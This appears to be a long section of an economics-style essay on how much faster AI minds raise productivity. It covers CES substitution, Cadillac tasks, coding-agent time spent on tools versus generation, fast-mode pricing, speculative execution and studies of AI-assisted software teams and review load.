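The gain rises with σ in one column and falls in the other. Suppose a survey finds that people spend a tenth of their time on tasks that AI has made five times faster. If those tasks are complements to the rest of the job, they must have taken a much larger share of time before, about 36 percent if σ is 0, and AI has saved most of that time. If σ is 2, they took only about 2 percent before, and people have since moved time into them from other useful work because they became faster. The last entry is impossible because a worker with perfect substitutes would spend all the time on the faster task.

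Cunningham guesses that language models mostly speed up substitutes. He says they let him do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but mostly on tasks such as fact-checking and making charts that he wouldn't otherwise spend the time on. If that is typical, people who ask workers how they use AI today and multiply by the speed-up will greatly overestimate the gain.

### Hulten's theorem

For small improvements, we can ignore σ. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that in an efficient economy, the effect of a small productivity gain in one industry depends only on that industry's sales as a share of GDP. For a worker, the equivalent is the share of time spent on a task. If a task takes up a tenth of a worker's time and becomes 1 percent faster, output rises by about 0.1 percent.

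Cunningham's calculations show that σ has little effect on the gain when the speed-up is small. If half of a person's work becomes 1.1 times faster, the gain is between 4.8 and 5.0 percent for every σ from 0 to 2. With the fivefold speed-up, the gain ranges from 8.7 to 40 percent over the same values of σ.

Baqaee and Farhi criticize the way economists use Hulten's theorem. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4 percent of US GDP, so the theorem implies that an equal fall in productivity in either would do equal damage. But a large failure of the electricity supply would surely be much worse, because other industries can't easily replace electricity. They estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61 percent when such effects are included, compared with 0.23 percent when they are not. The theorem is exact for large changes only in the Cobb–Douglas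 case.

Making a mind 100 times faster (a k of 100) is not a small change. The simple version of the rule, in which the gain is 1 + f(k − 1), gives 60.4 for the research project. This formula equals (1 − f) + fk, so using it for such a large change amounts to assuming a σ of 2. A logarithmic version, in which the log of the gain is f times the log of k, gives 15.8 and corresponds to a σ of 1. For a k of 1.01, the two versions give almost the same gain.

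METR discusses a real estimate of this kind, made in 2025 by Tamkin and McCrory, two researchers at Anthropic. They estimated that using the company's chatbot, Claude, raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17 percent. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11 percent of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80 percent, making them five times as fast. The estimated gain is close to the Cobb–Douglas result, 0.11 times the natural logarithm of 5.

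METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, although taking those shares from a list of tasks that predates AI might seem to make it too low. Each item on the list is a group of tasks, such as preparing memos and other documents. Claude may well write a particular memo five times faster, but the worker may have asked for that memo only because Claude could write it. The worker's other memos, which depend on knowing the office or the client, may take nearly as long as before. METR points out that if workers switch tasks within a group enough in this way, even a huge speed-up on the tasks they give to Claude can come with only a tiny gain in value.

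### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term *Cadillac tasks* for work that people do only because AI has reduced the time or effort it takes. The name seems to come from Cunningham's draft, which likens language models to a change that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, rather than one that makes all cars cheaper. Someone who used to drive a Toyota gets a nicer car, but it would be odd to say he has gained the full difference in price, because he never thought a Cadillac was worth the extra money.

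METR (2026), a report on a survey of technical workers, gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website. The website takes four hours, a tenth of the working week, but might have taken 30 times as long without AI. The uplift on new tasks is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9. The academic made no websites before, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.

Suppose the academic would have given up at most ten hours of other work to have the website. The website is then worth ten hours of ordinary work. Adding the 36 hours left for ordinary work in a 40-hour week makes the week worth 46 ordinary hours, an uplift in value of 1.15. The figure of 3.9 comes from counting the website as 120 hours of work, far more than the academic would have given up for it.

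The same reasoning explains why new-task figures are too high in general. As the time a task takes falls gradually from its old level to its new one, the worker takes on more of the task, and each addition has only just become worth doing. If every hour has the same value to the worker, the total gain is the area under the demand curve, which shows how many of a task the worker would do for each amount of time it could take. The old-task measure counts the full saving only for the tasks the worker already did, while the new-task measure counts it for every task the worker does now, including those that became worthwhile only at the end of the fall. The error is modest for pull requests, which the engineer was already writing. Cunningham and Whitfill show that it can be arbitrarily large when the worker did none of a task before and does a lot of it now.

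Gustafson's law has this problem whenever nobody would have run the larger job on the slower machine. Gustafson compared Sandia's large wave simulation with a five-month run on one processor, but an engineer with one processor would probably have used a coarser grid.

In an example from his own work, Cunningham spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT review the literature on some question, which would take him eight hours by himself. The speed-up is 96, and by Gustafson's formula his productivity would have doubled. If he had always spent five minutes a day on such reviews, σ would be 1 and the gain would be about 5 percent. If he did none before and wouldn't miss them much, the gain would be smaller still.

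Cadillac tasks may still be worth a lot. The academic made no websites before, but this shows only that a website was worth less than 120 hours of other work, and it might have been worth 100. Cunningham and Whitfill have better evidence for one case, because they know what happened when the task took an intermediate amount of effort. One of them began making personal apps when Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. He hadn't made any with earlier tools, though they had already made apps much quicker to build. So an app was worth less to him than the effort it took with those tools, which is a much tighter limit than the months it would have taken by hand.

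The CES formula can't value a task that took no time before, because f is 0 and the formula gives a gain of exactly 1, whatever the value of k. Cunningham gives the similar example of an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99 percent. At today's prices, people spend almost nothing on gold, and a small discount would hardly change that. At a hundredth of the price, they might use it in place of steel or bronze. No single σ estimated from small price changes would predict this. A faster mind may do many things that no person has ever had time for, and it is equally hard to infer their value from how people divide their time now.

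Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers say AI makes them two to ten times more productive while national productivity grows only modestly. The workers METR surveyed reported a median gain of 3x in speed and 1.4x to 2x in value. The speed gain is larger, as expected, but both figures are the workers' own guesses. As a more direct test, Cunningham proposes making AI slightly less convenient, for example by having people solve puzzles for five minutes before each use, and seeing which tasks they stop doing.

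## An AI agent that waits for its tools

A coding agent is close to a literal example of a faster mind. It thinks by generating text, which providers can speed up with better chips, but those chips do not speed up the compilers, test programs and websites it uses.

An agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. Suppose a programmer asks one to repair a failing test. The model generates some reasoning and then a command, for example to open a file. Another program runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, which the model uses to generate its next command. The loop ends when the model generates an answer for the programmer instead of a command. In the simplest version, the model does nothing while a command runs, so the running time is the total generation time plus the total tool time. Generation is the thought-bound part, and f is its share of the running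 time.

### Where the time goes

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions of everyday work with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. On average, a request took 4.3 minutes and involved nine rounds of generation and eleven tool calls. Generation took 41 percent of the total time and tools took the rest.

The time divides differently in other tasks. For *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) ran agents on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Tools took 39 percent of the time on coding benchmarks. In web search, waiting for web services and summarising pages took about 60 percent. When agents answered questions from a local collection of Wikipedia passages, searching the collection took 62 percent.

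Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, found that tools took a larger share of the time. The simulated desktop took over 70 percent of the time for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, and experiments took 90 percent for an agent that does machine-learning research. By contrast, *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that generation took 96 to 98 percent of the time on DABStep, a set of data-analysis questions.

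Amdahl's formula turns these shares into gains for the whole task:

| Task | f before the speed-up | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 97% | 1.94 | 7.9 | 25 | 33 |
| Coding benchmarks | 61% | 1.44 | 2.22 | 2.52 | 2.56 |
| Everyday coding | 41% | 1.26 | 1.58 | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Web search | 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| Questions about Wikipedia | 38% | 1.23 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
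| Operating a desktop | 30% at most | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Machine-learning research | 10% at most | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Except in data analysis, a k of 10 already brings most of the possible gain.

Each step's share of the time depends on the equipment as well as the task. In the coding runs of *AgentCgroup* (2026), starting up the agent and its isolated workspace took 31 to 48 percent of the time, more than the tools themselves took. An operator could probably avoid much of that by preparing workspaces in advance. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) ran Toolformer, a model that sends sums to the online calculator WolframAlpha, on two computers. Generation took about 88 percent of the time on the first and 77 percent on the second, which had a faster graphics processor. If the calculator took the same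 time in both cases, generation was about 2.2 times faster on the second computer and the whole task about 1.9 times faster.

An average share can also misrepresent a typical request. In the records from Zhu and colleagues, the median request spent 29 seconds on generation and 0.3 seconds on tools. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4 percent of calls but 85 percent of tool time. Someone who mostly makes small requests would therefore get nearly the full benefit of a faster model, even though the speedup limit for all the recorded hours is 1.69. That limit also leaves out the time between requests, when the agent waits for a person to read, think and type.

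### Faster answers and busier tools

Choi and colleagues tested how much the model's speed matters for the whole task. They replayed recorded runs with the model's responses at their original speed and at a half and a third of it, while a new request arrived every two seconds. Going from the slowest setting to the original speed is a k of 3. The gain depended on how many processor cores the tools had to share:

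| Task | Gain with 2 cores | Gain with 8 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about Wikipedia | 1.01 | 1.48 |
| Web search | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Coding | 1.50 | 2.59 |

Web search behaves as Amdahl's law predicts, because the agent mostly waits for other companies' computers. In coding, the faster responses sent requests to the tools closer together, which caused a queue. With two cores, the tools hit their processor limit in 78 percent of the periods measured, up from 41 percent with the slowest responses. Because the queue slowed the tools, Amdahl's formula would have overestimated the gain. The remedy was to add cores, which is easy for a test program, but a laboratory may not be able to add capacity as easily.

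A faster model may also use its speed to work differently. The agents in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) had a fixed amount of clock time and spent 54 to 73 percent of it running tools. With the longer time limit, the smallest and fastest of three related models took a median of 36 steps, compared with 24 for the two larger ones, but its steps were shorter, so counting steps would exaggerate how much more it got done.

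### What faster serving costs

In 2026, customers could pay extra to run the same model faster. According to Anthropic's developer page *Fast mode*, the mode generates up to 2.5 times as many output tokens (words or parts of words) per second without changing the model's abilities. When the mode launched in February, it cost six times the normal price for Opus 4.6, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude*. For Opus 4.8, this fell to twice the normal price, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. Anthropic has since extended the mode to Opus 5.5.

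OpenAI's fast mode for Codex is 1.5 times as fast as normal. OpenAI's *Speed*, a page of the Codex documentation, says it uses 2.5 times the usual credits for GPT-5.5 and twice as many for GPT-5.4. In August 2026 OpenAI announced Ultrafast, a much faster service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast Preview*, reports a speed of up to 750 tokens per second, or 14 times the standard speed, but no published price. Cerebras' *Getting the most out of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna* gives the same 750 tokens per second but calls it up to ten times faster, presumably because Cerebras used a different baseline.

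GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark generates over 1,000 tokens per second, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026). But it is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so its token speed is not a clean example of k.

All of these figures measure how fast the model writes, which matters less for the whole task. With the 41 percent share from everyday coding, Amdahl's formula gives these gains:

| Speed of generation | Gain for the whole task | Price compared with standard |
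|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Codex fast mode) | 1.16 | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2.5 times (Claude fast mode) | 1.33 | 2 times for Opus 4.8 |
| 14 times (Ultrafast) | 1.61 | not published |

Even these gains may be too high, because the model has to process its input before it can write the first token, and faster writing doesn't shorten that wait. Zhu and colleagues estimated the wait at about 3.1 seconds per step for Codex. A median step then produced 184 tokens, which takes about 3 seconds at the median writing speed. If writing became 14 times faster and the initial wait stayed the same, generation in such a step would be only about 1.8 times faster overall. Specialised chips may well shorten the initial wait too, but a figure for output tokens per second doesn't measure that wait.

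For many users the premium is still worth paying, since a programmer's time costs more than tokens. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other urgent work, and standard speed for long autonomous runs. This fits the measurements, because long runs often include many slow tool calls and nobody is waiting for the results.

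### The critical path

A baker needs 40 minutes to bake a cake, 15 to make the icing and 5 to spread it. Doing these one after another takes an hour. If the baker makes the icing while the cake is in the oven, the job takes 45 minutes, although no step is faster. The *critical path* is the chain of steps that must follow one another and takes the most time. Here it is baking, then spreading. Making the icing in one minute instead of 15 would save 14 minutes in the first arrangement and nothing in the second, because the icing is no longer on the critical path.

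An agent can shorten its critical path by issuing several independent commands at once. Three web searches of ten seconds each then take ten seconds instead of thirty. Today's agents rarely do this when they write software. Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 tool calls per step. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 212 long programming runs by Claude and Codex agents. The runs spent an average of 9,315 seconds in tools, and parallel calls saved 54 of those seconds.

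Much more of the agents' work could overlap than their behaviour suggests. Yu and colleagues traced which files each of six successive commands in one run read and changed. The agent had issued the commands one after another, but the longest chain in which each command needed the result of the one before it had only four. If every command took a minute, running each as soon as its inputs were ready would take four minutes instead of six.

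The agent can also keep thinking while a slow command runs. Codex can start a command and return to it later, but it seems to spend most of the intervening time waiting. Three-quarters of the tool time that Zhu and colleagues could measure precisely for Codex went to a tool used mainly to wait for an earlier command or interrupt it. A company with many users can use the waiting time to process other people's requests. Raj and colleagues divided requests into small groups so that the graphics processor could generate text for one group while the ordinary processor ran tools for another. This made the median request up to 1.7 times faster.

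Even if a single everyday coding task could overlap all its generation with its tool calls, 100 seconds of work would still take 59, a speedup of 1.69 times. An infinitely fast model would give the same speedup, because either way only the tool time remains. To go further, the agent has to overlap the tool calls with one another or avoid some of them, for example by reusing stored results. In a commercial search agent that Chang and colleagues studied, repeated queries accounted for 67 percent of all search calls.

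### Guessing the next step

Agents usually choose each command after seeing the result of the last one, so it is hard to run commands at the same time. A *speculative* call starts a command before the agent asks for it. While a tool runs, a second model guesses the agent's next command, and the system runs the guess immediately. If the agent issues the same command, its result may already be available. If not, the system discards the guess, wasting some work.

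In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) tried this in games, online shopping and web search. Up to 55 percent of the guesses were right, and tasks took up to 20 percent less time. Guessing several possible commands at once makes it more likely that one is right, but costs more.

Yu and colleagues' system guesses further ahead. One small model predicts the agent's next command, and another predicts its result so that the first can predict the command after that. Each guessed command runs in a private copy of the workspace, and the system records which files the command reads. When the agent issues its next command, the system uses the result from the private copy only if the command matches the guess and none of those files has changed.

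With this system, agents finished 100 tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified 1.31 times faster and 28 command-line tasks 1.35 times faster. On 18 much longer programming tasks, the average speedup was 1.27 times, measured at equal progress when a run hit its six-hour limit. When the system guessed only one harmless command ahead, the speedup on the long tasks was 1.16 times. The share of SWE-bench tasks solved stayed at 41.7 percent. The speedup varied with the share of time spent in tools, ranging from 1.03 to 2.07 times on individual long tasks.

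Guessing nearly doubled the computing for a speedup of about 1.3 times, a trade much like paying double for Claude's fast mode. The guessing models needed 1,480 seconds of graphics-processor time per task, on top of the main model's 1,640, and the tools' processor time rose by 56 percent. Only 42 percent of the guesses were used.

Some steps can't safely run early. An email sent on a guess can't be unsent, and *AOSpec* (2026), which describes a similar system, also excludes commands whose effects the system can't isolate. Yu and colleagues' system doesn't guess file edits either, because their content depends on what the agent has just read.

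Speculation becomes more valuable as the mind speeds up, but also harder. On SWE-bench, tools took 35 of every 100 seconds and generation took the other 65. If generation were ten times faster, it would take 6.5 seconds while tools still took 35, and hiding all the tool time would make the task another 6.4 times faster. But the system would have to run more than five tool calls at once, on average, to fit 35 seconds of calls into 6.5. In Yu and colleagues' tests, no chain of guesses produced more than four usable results in a row.

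A faster mind could instead prepare for several results at once. During a one-minute test, a mind with a k of 100 has 100 minutes of its own time, enough to plan a response to every likely outcome. But running the next command for each outcome requires a separate copy of the workspace. With two possible results per step, covering every sequence of ten steps would take 1,024 copies.

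## Software teams with coding agents

A person usually has to check a coding agent's work before it becomes part of a product, and that person reads no faster than before. Software teams keep dated records of nearly every step, so researchers can trace the effect of faster coding through to the finished program.

Most teams follow much the same steps. A developer writes lines of code in one or more files and saves each set of related changes as a *commit*. One or more commits make up a pull request, which colleagues review before they merge it into the main version of the program. Each program has its own *repository*, which stores all its files, and from time to time the team publishes a numbered *release* for people to use.

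### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The working paper, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), combines GitHub's public records with internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. It covers three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task unsupervised and then submit a pull request.

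People often take up a new tool at the start of a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool and who had been similarly active at the same time of year, one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison, because many of them probably used AI without leaving a public trace. For both members of each pair, Demirer and colleagues measured how far weekly output rose above its average in the eleven weeks before adoption. The table gives the difference between the two for weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting had passed:

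| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The effects of the three generations of tools add up, because developers who adopt a newer tool usually keep the older ones. Commits rise by about 40 percent with autocomplete, 140 percent when developers also use interactive agents, and 180 percent with all three. Releases rise by only about 30 percent.

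Busy periods don't seem to explain much of this. Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI, and found no lasting rise in commits. For Docker, a programming tool that may itself make people more productive, they found a lasting rise of 23 percent.

The percentages are averages over developers, though, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a full-time professional. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent in the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent in the most active. The release figures also come from a much smaller group, because Demirer and colleagues had to exclude developers with no releases in the weeks before adoption. The drop from commits to releases is too large for these problems to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

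Demirer and colleagues also checked whether the extra software was being used. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together collected no more ratings in their first three months than before. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell.

The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps have no audience. But if the number of new apps doubled while that share rose, about a third more apps than before would still have reached ten ratings, so some users may have found an app that suits them better. The apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to try them, since users' attention is a slow step that coding tools don't speed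 up.

### Where the σ of 0.25 comes from

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain of stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage, y₍ₛ₋₁₎, with the effort that goes into the current one, eₛ:

yₛ = (α × y₍ₛ₋₁₎^ρ + (1 − α) × eₛ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Economists call this a *nested* CES function, because the output of one CES function is an input to the next. At the second stage, for example, the inputs are lines of code and the work of assembling them into correct files. Now suppose the previous stage supplies A times as much as before and the effort at this stage stays the same. The stage's output then rises by a factor of

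gain = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ),

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the previous stage supplies 1 percent more. The result becomes the A of the next stage, and so on up to releases.

The estimate uses only the autocomplete column, because autocomplete helps with writing code but not with any later stage. Demirer and colleagues started from its gain in lines of code, a factor of 3.28, and looked for the values of θ and σ that best reproduced the other five gains. The overall rate at which the gains shrink mostly determines θ, while the shape of the decline determines σ. When the stages are strong complements, most of the gain is lost at the first stage and less at each later one.

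The best-fitting values were a θ of 0.75 and a σ of 0.25. With these, the formula gives gains of 54 percent for files (51 measured), 30 percent for commits (36 measured), 19 percent for pull requests (11 measured), 13 percent for repositories (14 measured) and 9 percent for releases (10 measured). The fit is good, but it uses two adjustable numbers to match five and assumes that θ and σ are the same at every stage.

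This formula holds effort at the later stages fixed, whereas in the CES formula for a worker who can choose new tasks, the worker moves saved hours to wherever they are most useful. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would move their time, but the equations for that case have no manageable solution. If coding is half of the work, σ is 0.25 and the supply of code becomes unlimited, output rises by a factor of at most 1.26 with fixed effort, or 2.52 if the worker can move the saved hours.

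At a σ of 0.5, the fixed-effort formula becomes 1/((1 − θ) + θ/A), which is Amdahl's formula with θ in place of f. A σ of 0.25 therefore implies smaller gains than Amdahl's law. Under Amdahl's law, a developer who finishes the coding early can start the next job early, whereas under the fixed-effort formula the saved time goes unused.

The fitted values fit agents poorly. They imply that even an infinite supply of code would raise the number of files changed by only 59 percent and releases by 9.5 percent. Interactive agents raised files changed by 187 percent and releases by 20 percent. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help with the later stages, by assembling changes across files and preparing them for review. A higher σ for agents would produce a similar gap, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Under either one, 0.25 describes the autocomplete of 2022, and applying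 it to a system that also does some of the assembling and reviewing would be a mistake.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

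The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of the increase. He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after the developer started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that starting to use AI multiplied output by 1.46, and other versions of the analysis gave factors from about 1.14 to 2. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

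Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, then kept rising for months. He and colleagues could not tell whether practice or better models caused the later rise. The GitHub data suggest it was better models, since the gain among early users of Claude Code jumped after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025.

Reviewers came under pressure as the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Roughly half of all pull requests continued to get a human approval without any comment.

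If total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the share with a written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, the number with a comment grew about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. If the company had required comments on 39 percent of pull requests, and reviewers had found no more time to write them, its output could have grown only about 1.7-fold.

The company avoided that limit by changing how it reviewed code. AI reviewed about 19 percent of pull requests at first and 84 percent by the end, and late in the period the company approved some automatically. It is hard to say whether AI review was as good as human review. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as code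 that works now but will be hard to maintain.

The company was also an unusually favorable place for AI, with no limits on the use of AI tools. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and by only 12 percent in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance.

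Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be giving each line less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations, including prominent AI developers. Comments per thousand changed lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no detectable use of AI. People reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive AI users account for much of the difference.

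### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa used that figure to estimate how much more each researcher achieved. The note gives his own opinion, and he says others at METR disagree.

Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI sped up nothing else. If code were a strict complement to the rest of the job, every hour's worth of code would need an hour of planning, reading and running experiments. Even if coding took no time, a researcher could only double that other work, by spending the whole day on it instead of half, so the useful code could at most double too. If the eightfold rise is real and the extra code is useful, σ can't be 0.

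For other values of σ, Kwa uses the CES formula in which researchers divide their time as well as possible. The amount of code rises by the speed-up of coding, k, multiplied by the change in the time spent on it. If coding became 23.3 times faster and its share of time fell from 50 to 17 percent, for example, researchers would produce about eight times as much code. For each σ, only one k is consistent with the observed rise:

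| σ | Researcher's uplift | Speed-up of coding (k) | Share of time spent coding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | impossible | – |
| 0.3 | 2.56 | about 114 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 23.3 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 12.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 5.7 | 70% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 3 | 3.07 | 4.2 | 95% |

The uplift barely changes from row to row because two effects nearly cancel, as METR's interactive version of the calculation, *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, shows. When σ is low, coding must have become much faster to produce so much code, but the extra code is worth less. When σ is high, part of the extra code comes from more hours spent coding, and each extra line is worth more.

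This is partly luck, because the two effects cancel best when the amount of code rises by a factor of about 7.4 (e squared). If code had risen a hundredfold, the same method would give an uplift of 3.8 at a σ of 0.5 and 26 at a σ of 2. The result also depends on Kwa having started from the amount of code instead of the speed of coding. Someone who knew only that coding had become eight times faster per hour would get an uplift of 2.2 at a σ of 0.5 and 4.5 at a σ of 2.

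Kwa then uses the last two columns to put a lower limit on σ. He thinks it reasonable to assume that coding at Anthropic became less than 23 times faster and still takes more than 17 percent of researchers' time. If so, σ is at least 0.5.

AI probably speeds up writing routine, low-stakes code more than writing high-stakes code, where a mistake would have serious consequences. In a second version of the model, Kwa assumes that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of that for low-stakes code. If each kind took half of the coding time before AI, low-stakes code would now be written 22.6 times faster and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster, for an uplift of 2.49. His central estimate for this version is about 2.5, with a plausible range of 2.33 to 2.66.

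He discusses three main ways in which that could be too high:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's useful code would have risen 4.4 times and the uplift would be about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two, because code per person kept rising, from 2.5 to 5.8 to 8 times the old level, after AI already wrote most of it.
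- Researchers may produce a lot of barely useful code, such as a web page that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. These are Cadillac tasks. Kwa argues that his colleagues write such code less than 25 times faster with AI, so it must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as the code they would otherwise write by hand, or they wouldn't bother.
- People may spend their time badly, for instance because coding with AI is fun. Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

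The last two are hard to rule out, because the model assumes that researchers write code only when it is the best use of their time. But AI probably helps with more than code. If it also made researchers 1.3 times faster at everything else, the Cobb–Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had come well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. That is consistent with an uplift of 2.5 for each researcher, because the company's progress also depends on computing power.

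### Whether the two values of σ conflict

If σ were 0.25 for Anthropic's researchers, Kwa's model would need coding to be about 270 times faster and to take only 1.5 percent of their time, which is hard to believe. But the two estimates of σ cover different kinds of substitution. Demirer and colleagues measure how well extra raw code makes up for too little assembling and reviewing. Kwa's σ measures how well code that has already been assembled, reviewed and merged makes up for too little of a researcher's other work. Raw code can be a poor substitute for review even if merged code is a better substitute for other research work.

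The tools also differ. The 0.25 figure comes from autocomplete, which left all the later stages to people, whereas Anthropic's agents in 2026 could do some of that work themselves. Demirer and colleagues also hold later effort fixed, while Kwa lets researchers shift their hours. It is unclear which way this second difference affects the comparison. The estimate of σ would be too high if developers used the saved time to review more code, and too low if they neglected review to write more code.

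Kwa's lower limit on σ is also fairly uncertain, because it assumes that eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. If the true increase in useful code is 4.4 times, and coding still takes at least 17 percent of researchers' time, σ could be as low as 0.38. It could be lower still if much of the code is barely useful.

The right σ for a faster mind depends on how much of the job it takes over. If it only writes code, the low value is reasonable, because code is likely to pile up waiting for review. If it also assembles, tests and reviews the code, those stages speed up together, and the gain depends on how useful more finished software is.

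### When the AI supplies the judgement

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Jacky Liang models a task as a long series of decisions, with human judgement as the serial share. A fraction ν of these decisions is novel, meaning that the agent can't work out what the person wants and has to be told. The person also checks the agent's output, corrects its mistakes and divides the task into suitable pieces. Each of these jobs takes effort in proportion to the number of decisions, so a task twice as large needs twice as much human effort, however good the agent is.

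In Liang's simulation of a task with 30 percent novel decisions, a person spends 0.84 units of effort per decision with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with a much more capable one. Of that 0.36, the person spends 0.30 telling the agent what to do, 0.02 checking and about 0.04 making corrections. Even a perfect agent that needed no checking would leave the 0.30, so better agents can reduce human effort by a factor of at most 2.8, which is a form of Amdahl's limit. Liang chose the parameters, so the numbers only illustrate the argument.

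Liang's model of a whole team gives a similar result. When each person's agents produce ten times as much, the size of the fastest team falls from 100 people to 18, because everyone has to fit their work with everyone else's much larger output. The project still finishes only 1.8 times as fast. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer also recommends smaller teams and wants companies to put more of their resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software.

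A faster mind thinks as well as a capable human, so it could supply much of this judgement itself. Suppose a software project takes 100 hours, with 60 for writing code, 30 for deciding what to build and reviewing it, and 10 for running tests. If AI makes only the writing 100 times faster, Amdahl's formula gives an overall speedup of 2.46. If the AI also decides and reviews at that speed, the speedup is 9.2, and the time spent running tests keeps it below 10 however fast the AI works. With people still deciding and reviewing, making the writing 1,000 times faster would raise the speedup only to 2.50, so handing over the judgement helps far more than any further increase in writing speed.

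It also matters whether the agents are faster or just more numerous. Liang argues that extra agents don't help much with new research ideas, since each idea depends on understanding the last. But he accepts that a system thinking 100 times faster could get through a year of such ideas in a few days.

Some judgements are harder to hand over because they are about what somebody wants. Liang's example is a client who asks for an app that earns $100,000 a year. The client may turn down an app that is legally doubtful or likely to collapse after six months, but may not think of these conditions until they see such an app. A faster mind could prepare several versions in advance, or predict the client's choice from earlier choices, but it would still have to wait for the client to look. It would wait much less where a machine can check the result, as with a program that must pass the same tests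 in half the time.

People may also want to keep doing some of the reviewing themselves because they don't trust the AI enough, and they could still get most of the gain. If people in the 100-hour project kept 3 of the 30 hours of judgement, for the riskiest changes, the gain would be 7.2 instead of 9.2. This works only if someone can tell which changes are risky without reading all of them.

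## AI research with a fixed stock of computing power

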